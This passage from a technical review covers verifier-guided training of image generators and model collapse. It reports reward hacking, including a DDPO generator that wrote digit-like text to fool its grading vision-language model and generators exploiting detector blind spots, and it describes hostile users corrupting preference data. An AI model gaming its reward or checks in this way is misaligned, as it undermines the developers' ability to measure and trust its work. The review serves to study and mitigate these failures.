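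The regression model leaves out much of what matters for images. It has a single right answer, while a prompt has many, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that it reduces quality and variety to one distance. It also assumes that the verifier is wrong by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, but a detector may be accurate on ordinary photographs and badly wrong on images that no photographer would take. For such a detector, the equivalent of θ_c is the whole set of images that pass, including those that pass only because of a blind spot.

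### When some of the verdicts are hostile

If the verdicts come from users, as on Midjourney, someone may corrupt them on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to choose bad images on a rival's platform. They use the choice rule that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, but a share φ of the choices follows a hostile score r̃ instead of the honest score r. With large groups, their update rule gives

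$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+(1-\varphi)\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}+\varphi\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{p_t}[e^{r},e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

If the two scores are positively correlated, the images still improve in every round, but improvement is no longer guaranteed if the correlation is negative. Careless or eccentric users therefore do little lasting harm as long as they tend to prefer good images.

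Suppose honest users score a correct image one point higher than a wrong one, and hostile users score it one point lower. According to the update rule, the loop still ends with only correct images if fewer than 27% of the choices are hostile. If a third are hostile, the share of correct images levels off at 86%, and if half are, it levels off at 50%. In this example, where the generator starts with 20% correct images, a hostile minority can limit the generator's improvement but can't reverse most of it.

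Wei and Zhang also examine whether adding real images protects the training loop. They prove that a mixture of real and selected images keeps the average of e^r above its level in the real data if the scores are positively correlated. This guarantee does not extend to negative correlations, and they conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. Real data still limits the damage, because hostile users cannot change that part of the training set.

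The attack needs only a limited number of false choices. The attacker first learns the honest preferences from its own users, then looks for the choices whose reversal makes the correlation as negative as possible. A fixed detector is not vulnerable to this attack, but the formula also applies to an honest verifier with systematic errors, because the effect on training depends on the correlation, not on intent.

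### Reward hacking in image generators

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, the 2023 paper that introduced DDPO, reports a case in which the generator exploited a weakness in the model grading it. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and a vision-language model graded the images. The generator learned to add text resembling the requested number, which fooled the grading model even when the number of animals was wrong.

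Most reward hacking is less obvious. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro with four rewards and tracked how the images scored on measures outside the reward. The rewards were the learned reward model HPS, the detector Grounding DINO, the two combined, and a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge how well an image matches its prompt.

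Training on a single reward mostly improved the scores closest to that reward. With the detector or the vision-language model as the reward, scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. The detector also led to plain scenes with the objects in the centre, where they are easy to find. Training with HPS raised the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for objects and prompt match, and it produced garish, oversaturated colours.

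All four rewards also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one visibly faulty image for the same prompt, and scored both.

| Scorer | Clean image scores higher | Tie | Faulty image scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
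| Fine-tuned vision-language model | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward (new) | 161 | 2 | 39 |

None of the existing scorers reliably penalises the faults, but they fail in different ways. The detector gives both images the same score in most pairs, and when the scores differ, it usually scores the clean image higher. Filtering with it would not make the faults much more common, but would do little to remove faults that training introduces in some other way. The aesthetic score is higher for the faulty image in 58% of the pairs, so selecting by it would make faulty images more common.

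ArtifactReward, the proposed remedy, needs only about 200 example images. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic faults. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question by testing it on labelled examples. On WISE, a benchmark graded by GPT-4o, adding this score to the detector's reward raised the small Janus-Pro model's realism score from 0.410 to 0.555. Adding it to the HPS reward instead raised realism from 0.452 to 0.576 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547.

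Realism did not decline in every case. Training with the detector alone improved the small model's realism, which was only 0.355 before any training. In the larger version, the detector lowered realism slightly, from 0.547 to 0.517. A weak generator may gain more realism from learning to draw recognisable objects than it loses to the new faults.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

In the blind-spot example, the average verdict is 0.9 for a correct image, 1 for an exploiting one and 0 for the rest. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best distribution is again proportional to p₀(x)e^{r(x)/β}, which gives these shares:

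| β | Correct | Exploiting | Other failures | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 4% | 38% | 0.56 |
| 0.15 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 73% | 27% | 0% | 0.93 |
| 0.02 | 12% | 88% | 0% | 0.99 |

A strong penalty preserves many of the generator's original failures, and a weak one lets images that exploit the detector's errors dominate the output. The best strength is in between, but a developer can't find it from the detector's verdicts, because the average verdict keeps rising as the penalty weakens. The penalty does not distinguish exploiting images from correct ones. It helps because exploiting images are rare at the start, and it limits how much more common they can become.

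The penalty slows training. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval prompts for 2,000 steps, with and without a penalty. The last four columns of the table show scores that were not used as the training reward.

| Training | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
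| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty did well at keeping the images from degrading, but the GenEval score was 14 points lower after the same number of steps. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 with a penalty after longer training, so the lower score is at least partly due to slower training.

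### GARDO and the use of several verifiers

GARDO reduces this problem by applying the penalty only to suspicious images. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other models, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on GenEval but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward. The difference is 0.70, which suggests that the high reward may be false. GARDO penalizes the images with the largest differences, about 10% of the batch.

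GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator when the generator has moved a certain distance from it, or after a fixed number of steps. It multiplies the advantage of each successful image by that image's distance from the most similar image in the group. Failed images get no such adjustment, so the generator is not rewarded for an image that is only unusual.

GARDO matched the GenEval score of training without a penalty and lost much less quality. It also generalised better to a harder task. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, the GARDO-trained generator drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for GRPO without a penalty and 1% before training.

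The evidence for preserved quality is weaker than it looks in the table. The aesthetic score and ImageReward help choose which images get the penalty, so they aren't independent measures. On HPSv3, a learned reward model that GARDO did not use, the generator scored 9.27, lower than both the original generator and the one trained with the ordinary penalty. Replacing the reference also removes the fixed limit on how far the generator can move in total. When He and colleagues extended training on the lettering task from 600 to 1,400 steps, the lettering score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60.

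Several verifiers can also judge every image directly. In the earlier example with two independent verifiers, a correct image passes both checks 81% of the time. An exploiting image that always passes the first check but passes the second only half the time gets through less often than a correct one, so further rounds remove such images. If exploiting images pass the second check 85% of the time, they still have an advantage, but their share of the correct and exploiting images grows more slowly, from 1 in 21 (about 5%) at the start to 12% after 20 rounds. A different blind spot is therefore more important in a second verifier than high accuracy.

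Adding scores is less strict than requiring every check to pass, because a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, combining HPS with the detector gave more balanced results but still produced oversaturated pictures and structural faults. He and colleagues tried a weighted sum of lettering (0.8), the aesthetic score (0.1) and ImageReward (0.1), and the generator learned lettering much more slowly than with GARDO. The five rewards in *DiffusionNFT* worked better, but its developers introduced them in stages. Each additional verifier also has to run on every training image.

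### Retraining the judge

None of these remedies changes the verifier, so the generator can still learn to produce flaws that the verifier misses. Retraining the verifier on new failures could help it catch them, but only if a person or a separate system can identify those failures.

*ImageRSI* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retrains the verifier and leaves the generator unchanged. For each request, the generator draws an image, and a judge scores it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as its match with the request and its physical plausibility. If the image fails, a language model rewrites the prompt to correct the faults the judge described, and the generator tries again, up to twice. On 431 test requests, 53.4% of the first images met every requirement. Drawing a second image from the same prompt and letting the judge choose raised this to 55.0%, while a rewrite aimed at the described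 faults raised it to 65.7%.

The images from this process become training data for the judge. Another model supplies the correct scores and reasons, so an image isn't assumed to be good just because the old judge accepted it. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, first learns to imitate these annotations and then trains by reinforcement learning. If it accepts an image that badly misses the request, it gets a low reward that good scores elsewhere cannot offset.

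Training reduced the judge's average error against the annotating model's scores from 0.598 to 0.403 on 90 test images. With the trained judge, the system's success rate on the 500 requests in the MindBench benchmark rose from 38.6% to 48.2%. With the much larger GPT-6 Astra as the judge, it was 44.2%, so here too the strongest general model was not the best verifier. With 500 requests, the four-point gap between the two judges could be chance, but the gain of almost ten points from training is unlikely to be.

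The outside check in ImageRSI is a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which checks whether each final image meets a checklist. Its verdicts on test requests never influence those images. But on the researchers' own benchmark, the system composes prompts using written advice drawn from Gemini's verdicts on 530 other requests. This advice raised the success rate from 55.7% to 65.7%, and some of that gain may reflect what Gemini accepts. Measured against Gemini's checklists, the judge had a false-accept rate of 24.8% on this benchmark.

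If the annotating model has a blind spot, the judge will learn it. The generator is frozen, so it never trains on images that exploit the blind spot, which prevents the worst consequence. Han and colleagues describe a cycle in which each new judge is used to collect the data for the next, but they have not tested repeated cycles.

### The generator as its own judge

SOLACE, the method Kim and Cho present in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, uses no outside verifier during training. It adds known noise to a finished image and has the generator predict that noise. The reward is the negative logarithm of the average squared error, so an image scores well if the generator predicts the noise accurately. The idea is that a generator trained on a huge number of real images will predict the noise better when the image is realistic and fits its prompt.

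One test of this idea varied the sampling settings of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With 10 steps and no guidance, the average score was 0.31. Adding guidance raised it to 0.52, and doubling the steps to 20 raised it to 0.98. These scores matched the visible quality of the images. Training with the score as the reward then raised GenEval from 0.65 to 0.71 and lettering from 0.61 to 0.67, while scores for beauty and human preference hardly changed.

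Self-judging does not always work. The eigenvalue model in Feng and colleagues' work could not identify its own best answers. SOLACE may succeed because the denoising error reflects information learned from real images that ordinary sampling doesn't fully use, but SOLACE cannot add information the generator never learned. If the generator assigns high confidence to an image with the dog on the wrong side, the reward will not correct the mistake.

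The reward also favors blank images, because noise is easiest to predict in them. Kim and Cho's generator learned to produce blank or textureless pictures when they trained on more than the last 60% of the denoising steps or drew the training images without guidance. They avoided this by changing both settings and keeping a KL penalty.

SOLACE can partly repair the damage from training on another reward. Training on PickScore had lowered the generator's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.54 and raised its PickScore from 22.34 to 23.50. When Kim and Cho then applied SOLACE, GenEval rose to 0.77 and PickScore fell to 22.73, both above their original values.

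The outside checks, a user study and benchmarks such as GenEval, come after training. Forty participants gave about 3,600 answers and preferred the trained generator to the original for both realism and fit to the prompt. If the generator collapses during training, the reward goes up as the images turn blank, so someone has to look at the images or run a separate test to notice.

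## How errors build up when a model trains on its own samples

A generator trained repeatedly on its own images can get worse even when there is no verifier to exploit. In each round, it learns imperfectly from a limited number of images, then generates the training images for the next round. Over enough rounds, the small errors can add up to model collapse.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

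Suppose a generator produces a single number, such as the horizontal position of a dog, and its numbers follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In each round we draw n numbers, compute their mean and variance, and use the results as the new curve. The sample mean always lies in the middle of the sample, so the numbers are on average slightly closer to it than to the true mean. If we compute the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean, then

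$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{t+1}^2]=\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2],\qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per round, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, and about 37% of it is left after 100 rounds.

The variance that the curve loses becomes uncertainty about its position. Each sample mean differs from the current mean by a random amount, so the curve drifts as it narrows. After 100 rounds, its centre is typically 0.8 original standard deviations from where it started. If many developers ran this loop independently, their curves together would still cover the original range, but each curve would cover only a narrow part of it.

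A few wide curves pull up the 37% average, and the median run keeps only about 13% of its variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the usual correction, keeps the average at 100%, but the variance in the median run still falls to 36% because the random changes multiply. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99%.

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) analyses the same process for exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the bell curve. The averages that the model is fitted to match stay the same in expectation, but they change randomly until they reach a value that they cannot leave. If the model assigns a probability to each of several categories, a category that is missing from one sample gets probability zero and never comes back. Eventually only one category remains, and each category's chance of being the one that remains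 equals its initial probability. If sitting and lying dogs start out equally common, each pose is equally likely to disappear.

Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* that an image generator draws from a nearly continuous space rather than from such a list, and a combination missing from the training set can still appear later. The shrinking bell curve is therefore a better guide for images than the list.

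### Filtering leaves fewer samples

Suppose a developer draws 400 images for a prompt and 80 of them pass the detector. Even if those 80 are as varied as the rest, the expected variance falls by one part in 80 per round, instead of one part in 400 if the generator trains on all the images. After 50 rounds, 53% of the variance remains, compared with 88%. Rare kinds of image are also more likely to be missing. A pose that appears in 1% of the images has about a 45% chance of being absent from a random set of 80, compared with 1.8% for a set of 400.

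Weighting reduces the sample in a similar way. If image i has weight wᵢ and the weights are unrelated to the property we are measuring, the effective number of samples is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the earlier example of reward-weighted regression, 20 images had a weight of 148 and 80 had a weight of 1, so the 100 images count as only 21. Iterative Prompt Relabeling uses weights of 1 and 0.5, so the same 100 images count as 90. But they are spread over several captions, so no single caption gets all 90.

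A developer can offset this loss by drawing five times as many images, which takes more computation but doesn't require a longer training run. Drawing more images doesn't help if the filter keeps some correct images more often than others. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a result from the same year that biased selection can speed up collapse.

### The first experiments

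Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues popularized the term "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They found that the rare cases in the original distribution, called its tails, disappear when models train indiscriminately on model-made data, and they describe the damage as irreversible. They observed this in language models, Gaussian mixtures (sums of several bell curves) and variational autoencoders, which compress data and reconstruct it.

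The founding study of this effect in images is a 2023 paper by Sina Alemohammad and others, who called it Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD. According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), they trained diffusion models and GANs, an older type of image generator, on faces and handwritten digits. They also studied the effect of sampling methods such as guidance. In *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues summarise the main finding, which is that a loop generally deteriorates if it trains only on generated images, or on generated images plus a fixed set of real ones. Adding new real images in every round can prevent this.

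Bohacek and Farid (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, tested Stable Diffusion 2.1. They started with 900 real photos of faces, 30 for each of 30 combinations of age, sex and race, and had the generator produce a variation of each. They retrained the generator on these 900 images, used it to generate 900 new ones, and repeated this for five rounds. In other runs, they replaced some of the generated faces with real ones, so that generated faces made up 50%, 25%, 10%, 3.3% or 0% of the training set.

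Every version that trained on generated faces improved slightly in the first round but collapsed by the fifth. The faces were badly distorted, and when generated faces made up more than 10% of the training set, they also looked very similar to one another. The version trained only on real faces showed no damage, so repeated fine-tuning was not the cause. The same textured artifacts also appeared when the prompts described subjects outside the training, such as a dog walker or a football team.

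One of their controls resembles a verifier. In each round, they scored each generated image by its distance from real ones and replaced those that scored worse than the first batch's average. The generator collapsed just as fast. This is only one filter at one threshold, but it shows that removing the visibly worst images may not be enough. A detector that checks only objects and positions would be even less likely to detect a gradual change in texture.

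Bohacek and Farid also tried to repair the generator that had trained on 25% generated faces by retraining it for five rounds on real faces only. The distance between its images and real ones returned to the original level, but some faces still had artifacts. They write that the match between image and prompt almost recovered, but they report average CLIP scores of 35.1 for the original generator and 27.3 for the retrained one.

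Bohacek and Farid cite an experiment by Hataya and others that found less severe damage. Training on generated images had little effect on quality, although variety fell.

### Adding real images and keeping old ones

A collapse at 3.3% generated images is hard to reconcile with the theory. Quentin Bertrand and others analysed retraining on a mixture of real and generated data in 2023. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, this line of work finds that stability depends on how good the first model is, the share of real data and how the size of the training set changes. If the first model is good and the share of real data is large enough, the generator stays near its starting point but does not improve. Alemohammad and colleagues wrote in 2024 that real data mitigates the deterioration but does not fully prevent it.

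The bell curve shows why a moderate share is enough. Let α now be the share of real samples in each training set. Real samples pull the wandering mean back towards its true position, and the expected variance settles at

$$\frac{\sigma_\infty^2}{\sigma_0^2}=1-\frac{1}{n\alpha(2-\alpha)+1-\alpha}$$

With 100 samples per round, ten of them real, 95% of the variance survives however long the loop runs.

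Matthias Gerstgrasser and others proposed a different remedy in 2024, which is to add each round's samples to the old ones instead of replacing them. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that this provably limits the drift and that tests on language models, variational autoencoders and diffusion models confirmed it. In the bell-curve example, the samples added in round k make up only 1/k of the total, so they move the mean only 1/k as far. The share of the variance that survives is

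$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{nk^2}\right)\ge 1-\frac{\pi^2}{6n}$$

With 100 samples per round, the total loss is at most 1.6%, even after infinitely many rounds, but this requires a training set that grows every round.

Both remedies work well against random errors, which partly cancel, but less well against an error that goes in the same direction every time. Strong guidance, for example, may make each batch of images slightly more saturated than the images the generator learned from. The table shows the effect of each remedy on the bell curve with 100 new training samples per round. The last two columns are for the case where sampling shifts the output by one unit every round.

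| Training data | Variance left after 100 rounds | Shift after 6 rounds | Shift after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated samples only | 37% | 6.0 | 100 |
| 1 real sample in every 100 | 68% | 5.9 | 63 |
| 10 real samples in every 100 | 95% | 4.7 | 10 |
| 50 real samples in every 100 | 99% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Real samples at the start, then everything kept | 98% | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Training on 10% real samples preserves nearly all the variance but hardly slows the shift over six rounds. A large share of real samples stops the shift from growing but doesn't eliminate it, because the sampler still adds one unit of shift when it draws the final images.

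The second row relates to a result from Jangjoo and colleagues, who show that adding a single sample from outside the loop in every round can be enough to prevent collapse, however many generated samples are used. The published version appeared in *Physical Review Letters* on 14 May 2026, according to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*. In that article, Roudi says the next step is to test larger and more complex models.

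The result applies to exponential families fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed samples most probable. It doesn't cover neural networks, which Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge have far more parameters and work in a very different regime. A model can also avoid collapse without preserving the original distribution. For the bell curve with one real sample per round and a very large number of generated ones, the variance eventually averages two thirds of its original value, and half of the time it is below 46% of the original. The real sample takes about as many rounds to have an effect as there are samples in a batch, so it would make almost no difference to a loop of three or six rounds.

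Regularisation, which adds a preference for certain parameter values to the fit, can also prevent the collapse in some of these models, but not in others. For example, a Poisson distribution, which describes counts, still shrinks to zero under one common choice of preference unless outside data enters the loop.

A model can also avoid collapse and still gain nothing from more data. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that, for certain models, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This does not contradict the results on stability, which concern deterioration from round to round.

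### Errors particular to diffusion models

Two 2026 papers by Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan extend this theory to diffusion models. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, released in February, analyzes a loop in which a share α of each training set is fresh real data. It measures the distance between the generator and the real distribution with the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative error in how often the generator produces each kind of image. If a generator produces one kind of image 30% too often and half of the next training set is real, that kind is only 15% too common in the set. Mixing in real data scales each relative error by 1 − α, so it multiplies the divergence by (1 − α)². The next round of training then adds a new error.

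If ε_k² is the error that the network makes in round k when it estimates how to remove noise, the divergence D_N after N rounds satisfies

$$D_N+C\asymp\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(1-\alpha)^{2(N-1-k)}\,\varepsilon_k^2$$

where C is a constant and ≍ means equal up to constant factors. With 10% real data, an error from ten rounds ago still counts for 12% of its original size. With 50%, an error from three rounds ago counts for less than 2%. The formula requires that the errors be small and shrink fast enough for their sum over all rounds to stay finite. If they stay above some fixed size, the divergence can't go to zero, whatever the share of real data.

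In June, the same researchers described an error that remains even if the network learns perfectly. A sampler usually stops slightly before the noise level reaches zero, because the network's estimates become unstable there, so a little noise stays in every image. In a loop, the next generator learns that noise as part of the picture. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, prove that the loop then converges to

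$$p_\infty=\alpha R_1+\alpha(1-\alpha)R_2+\alpha(1-\alpha)^2R_3+\cdots$$

Here R_j is the distribution of real images after j passes through the sampler. Each pass adds an amount t₀ of noise, where t₀ is the noise level at which the sampler stops. The limit is a mixture of real images that have gone through the sampler once, twice, three times and so on. The average number of passes is 1/α, where α is the fraction of the data that is real, so it is ten if a tenth of the data is real. Without any real data, the loop ends in pure noise.

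The residual noise erases fine structure first. If we split the distribution into components from coarse to fine, numbered by their degree m, the share of each component that survives in the limit is

$$\frac{\alpha\,e^{-mt_0/2}}{1-(1-\alpha)\,e^{-mt_0/2}}$$

With α = 0.1 and t₀ = 0.01, a component of degree 1 keeps 95% of its strength, one of degree 20 keeps 49%, and one of degree 100 keeps 13%. "Fine" here refers to the shape of the distribution, such as its tails and separate peaks, not to small details in a picture.

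The proposed remedy is to stop the sampler closer to zero in each new round. If the stopping point approaches zero, the limit is again the real distribution. This result assumes a perfect network, and stopping too close to zero brings the instability back.

Khelifa and colleagues also retrained a generator for eight rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Its images lost fine detail, and the loss grew fastest when the share of real data was small. The residual noise could not have caused this, because it adds grain to a picture. The researchers attribute the loss of detail to smoothing by the trained network, so imperfect learning may matter more in practice than the error their theorem isolates.

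### Fine-tuning a pretrained generator

Most of the theory assumes that each round trains a new model. Detector loops instead fine-tune a large generator already trained on real images. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) counts this as the same loop, and the experiments on Stable Diffusion show that fine-tuned generators can collapse too.

Yoon and colleagues ran the broadest test, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a low-rank adapter on four small sets of images: Pokémon characters, illustrations, butterflies and celebrity faces. Each round started from the original generator, so damage could pass from one round to the next only through the images. They generated one image per prompt and did not filter the results. The images started to deteriorate in the third round and became unrecognisable two or three rounds later.

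They then varied the number of images, the learning rate, the length of the prompts and other settings, and the images deteriorated in every case. Deterioration was among the slowest when 90% of the images in each training set were real, but the distance from the original images still doubled in six rounds. The images also deteriorated when the images from all earlier rounds were kept, and when training continued from the latest generator instead of starting again.

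Guidance strength had the largest effect. At 7.5, a common setting, the images became oversaturated and filled with repeating patterns. At 1.0, which does not amplify the prompt, they blurred until no structure was left. The best values were 2.5 for the drawings and 1.5 for the photographs, which slowed both kinds of damage.

Yoon and colleagues explain this with a model from animal breeding. If a breeder keeps only the largest animals in each generation, the average size rises steadily while the variation in size settles at a constant level. In their model, guidance has the same effect as this selection, and the trait is the amount of fine detail in an image. Guidance at a strength of 7.5 is equivalent to keeping only the top 5% of images by this measure, and at a strength of 1.0 to keeping only the bottom 30%. Sampling with guidance therefore filters the training data even when the developer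 keeps every image.

This is the constant shift in the last two columns of the table, and it explains why keeping old images helped so little. It does not explain the doubling with 90% real images or the collapse Bohacek and Farid found with 96.7%. If training reproduced the mixture, that much real data should have kept the generator close to its state after the first round. Generated images may affect fine-tuning more than their share of the training data suggests, but neither experiment shows why.

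Yoon and colleagues' remedy, ReDiFine, slows the collapse but does not stop it. It leaves out the prompt 20% of the time during fine-tuning and reduces the guidance from step to step during sampling. On all four datasets, it did about as well as the best fixed guidance strength, without requiring a search for that strength.

### Six good rounds, then a decline

With a filter, fine-tuning can improve a generator for several rounds before accumulated errors make it worse. Zhang and colleagues, in *Generating on Generated*, ran eight rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.4, keeping 300 of 5,000 images each round. According to them, unfiltered loops collapse because most generated images do not show what people want and some contain impossible details, such as a person with seven fingers. Training on such images makes the next generator produce more of them.

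Their remedies are better prompts, the selection by automatic scores, and a weight that falls as an image moves away from what the original generator would draw. If d is an image's distance from the original generator's output, its weight is

$$w=\begin{cases}1 & d\le 35\\ e^{-(d-35)/2} & d>35\end{cases}$$

An image at a distance of 37 has a weight of 0.37, and one at 39 has a weight of 0.14. Much like a KL penalty, the weight keeps the generator near its starting point. It also penalises images that are unusual but good.

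Scores rose until the sixth round and then fell, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors in the generated images. At the peak, the score from the reward model HPS v2 was 7.0% above the original generator's. This gain is partly circular because the same family of reward models helped select the training images. Scores from PickScore and ImageReward, which were not used for selection, also improved. Eight participants in a user study preferred the sixth-round generator's images to the original's 69.0% of the time for their looks and 77.2% of the time for their fit to the prompt. Removing any one of the three remedies lowered the scores, and removing all three left the generator worse than at the start.

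The number of selected images also mattered, but not as the bell curve would suggest. Keeping 300 images per round worked better than keeping 100. Keeping 1,000 or 2,000 gave faster gains at first, but progress slowed after the third round and PickScore began to fall. All these images came from the same 5,000, so keeping more of them meant loosening the filter and letting in more faulty images. Getting more training images without loosening the filter requires generating more images to choose from. For Stable Diffusion 3, Zhang and colleagues generated 13,000 images per round and kept 1,000 after an additional check by hand, but they show only sample pictures from the three rounds.

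### Steering away from the generator's own patterns

Alemohammad and colleagues use the damage itself as a signal. Their method, SIMS, fine-tunes a copy of the generator on its own unfiltered images, which makes the copy worse. The difference between the copy and the original indicates the direction in which self-training leads, and the sampler then moves the opposite way. If s_r is the denoising prediction of the original generator and s_s that of the copy, the sampler uses

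$$s=(1+\omega)\,s_r-\omega\,s_s$$

This has the same form as classifier-free guidance, except that the damaged copy replaces the network run without a prompt. The parameter ω sets the strength.

A diffusion model trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs had an FID of 2.56 (lower is better). Fine-tuning it on 1.5 million of its own images raised the FID to 6.07, while SIMS used the same images to lower it to 1.73. The SIMS paper also reports that, with suitable values of ω, the procedure ran for 100 rounds without deteriorating. The real photographs stayed in the training set throughout, so the test doesn't show what would happen without them.

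SIMS works only if the copy trained on the original model's samples learns imperfectly. With unlimited samples, the copy would be identical to the original, and there would be nothing to steer away from. The copy would be too poor to give a useful direction if it had very few samples. Using about as many samples as there are images in the real dataset worked well.

Later methods reduce the computation this idea requires. *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples* (2026) describes Neon, which fine-tunes briefly on generated images and then moves the weights themselves in the opposite direction, so sampling needs only one network. The paper's own method keeps the generator frozen and trains a small adapter on generated images to supply the direction.

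In a detector loop, training on images that passed the detector teaches the generator to put the dog on the correct side, but it also causes the usual damage of self-training. Applying the same reversal to the whole change would undo both the improvement and the damage. To remove only the damage, a developer would have to train the copy on unselected images, so that it has the damage but not the improvement. Even then, SIMS could not teach the generator what "left" means, because that requires a verifier or real examples.

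Nate Gillman and others proposed correcting the samples before the model trains on them. In their 2024 experiments on human motion, a physics simulator corrected the generated movements, according to Yoon and colleagues. Correction removes errors without discarding samples, so it doesn't shrink the training set as filtering does. It works for motion because a simulator can compute a physically possible version of a bad movement. No comparable tool exists for pictures in general. Relabelling comes closest, but it changes only the caption, so a hand with seven fingers stays in the picture.

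### What carries over to a few rounds with a detector

The long-run results are weak evidence about a loop that stops after three rounds. DreamSync selected at least 2,000 images per round, and three rounds of refitting a bell curve to 2,000 of its own samples would reduce its variance by 0.15%. The claim that training only on generated data must end in collapse also depends on no outside information entering the loop, but a verifier supplies some.

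The sampling error can still be larger than one would expect from the total number of images. DreamSync kept at most one image per prompt, and Iterative Prompt Relabeling drew four. If a generator learned each prompt separately, training on four images per prompt would leave 42% of the variance within a prompt after three rounds, and training on one would leave none. A generator shares what it learns between prompts, so the real loss is smaller, by an amount that depends on how much it shares. Keeping several passing images per prompt is therefore safer than spreading the same number over more prompts, at least for variety within a prompt.

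Over a few rounds, constant errors matter more than random ones, which take longer to build up. Yoon and colleagues saw damage from the third round on, with the same kind of adapter and guidance strength that many detector loops use. They trained for 100 passes over each small dataset, compared with three in Iterative Prompt Relabeling, so fewer passes may delay the damage. Generating the training images with weaker guidance should also help, but the images would follow their prompts less closely, so fewer would pass the detector's check and the developer would have to generate more.

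A detector offers little protection against this kind of damage, because it still accepts an oversaturated image of a dog to the left of a car. The damage may also affect prompts that never appeared in the loop, as it did in Bohacek and Farid's experiment. Training on real images only partly repaired their generator, so it is safer to keep the original weights and return to them if the images get worse.

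## How to tell improvement from drift

A generator's pass rate can rise because more of its images are correct, because they exploit the verifier's errors, or because the generator now repeats one arrangement that reliably passes. To distinguish these cases, a developer needs measurements beyond the verifier's verdict and a baseline for the trained generator. Bhatnagar used best-of-N from the original generator, the simplest alternative to training, as the baseline.

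### How many original images one trained image is worth

His measure, the exchange rate, is the smallest N at which best-of-N from the original generator is correct as often as a single image from the trained one. If m of n images for a prompt are correct, the chance that a random set of N contains at least one correct image is

$$1-\binom{n-m}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}$$

For the dog and the car, with 20 correct images out of 100, the chance that at least one of N = 8 images is correct is 84%. If training raised the share of correct images from 20% to 84%, a single image from the trained model would be as likely to be correct as one picked from eight by the original model. This assumes a perfect picker, which finds a correct image whenever there is one. A real picker makes mistakes, so it would need more than eight images to reach 84%.

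Bhatnagar studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the public version trained using Flow-GRPO with the GenEval reward and a small KL penalty. He wrote 398 test prompts in GenEval's style, none of them used in training. Of these, 258 describe harder combinations of objects that the reward's detector can recognize, such as three objects with three colours, and 140 include other everyday objects, such as a crown or a pretzel. He generated at least 32 images per prompt with each model, using the same starting noise for both.

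An image counted as correct only if two judges passed it: the detector OWLv2, combined with GenEval's rules, and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. A third model, InternVL3.5, was the picker. Bhatnagar fixed these choices and one main test in a written plan before generating any test images.

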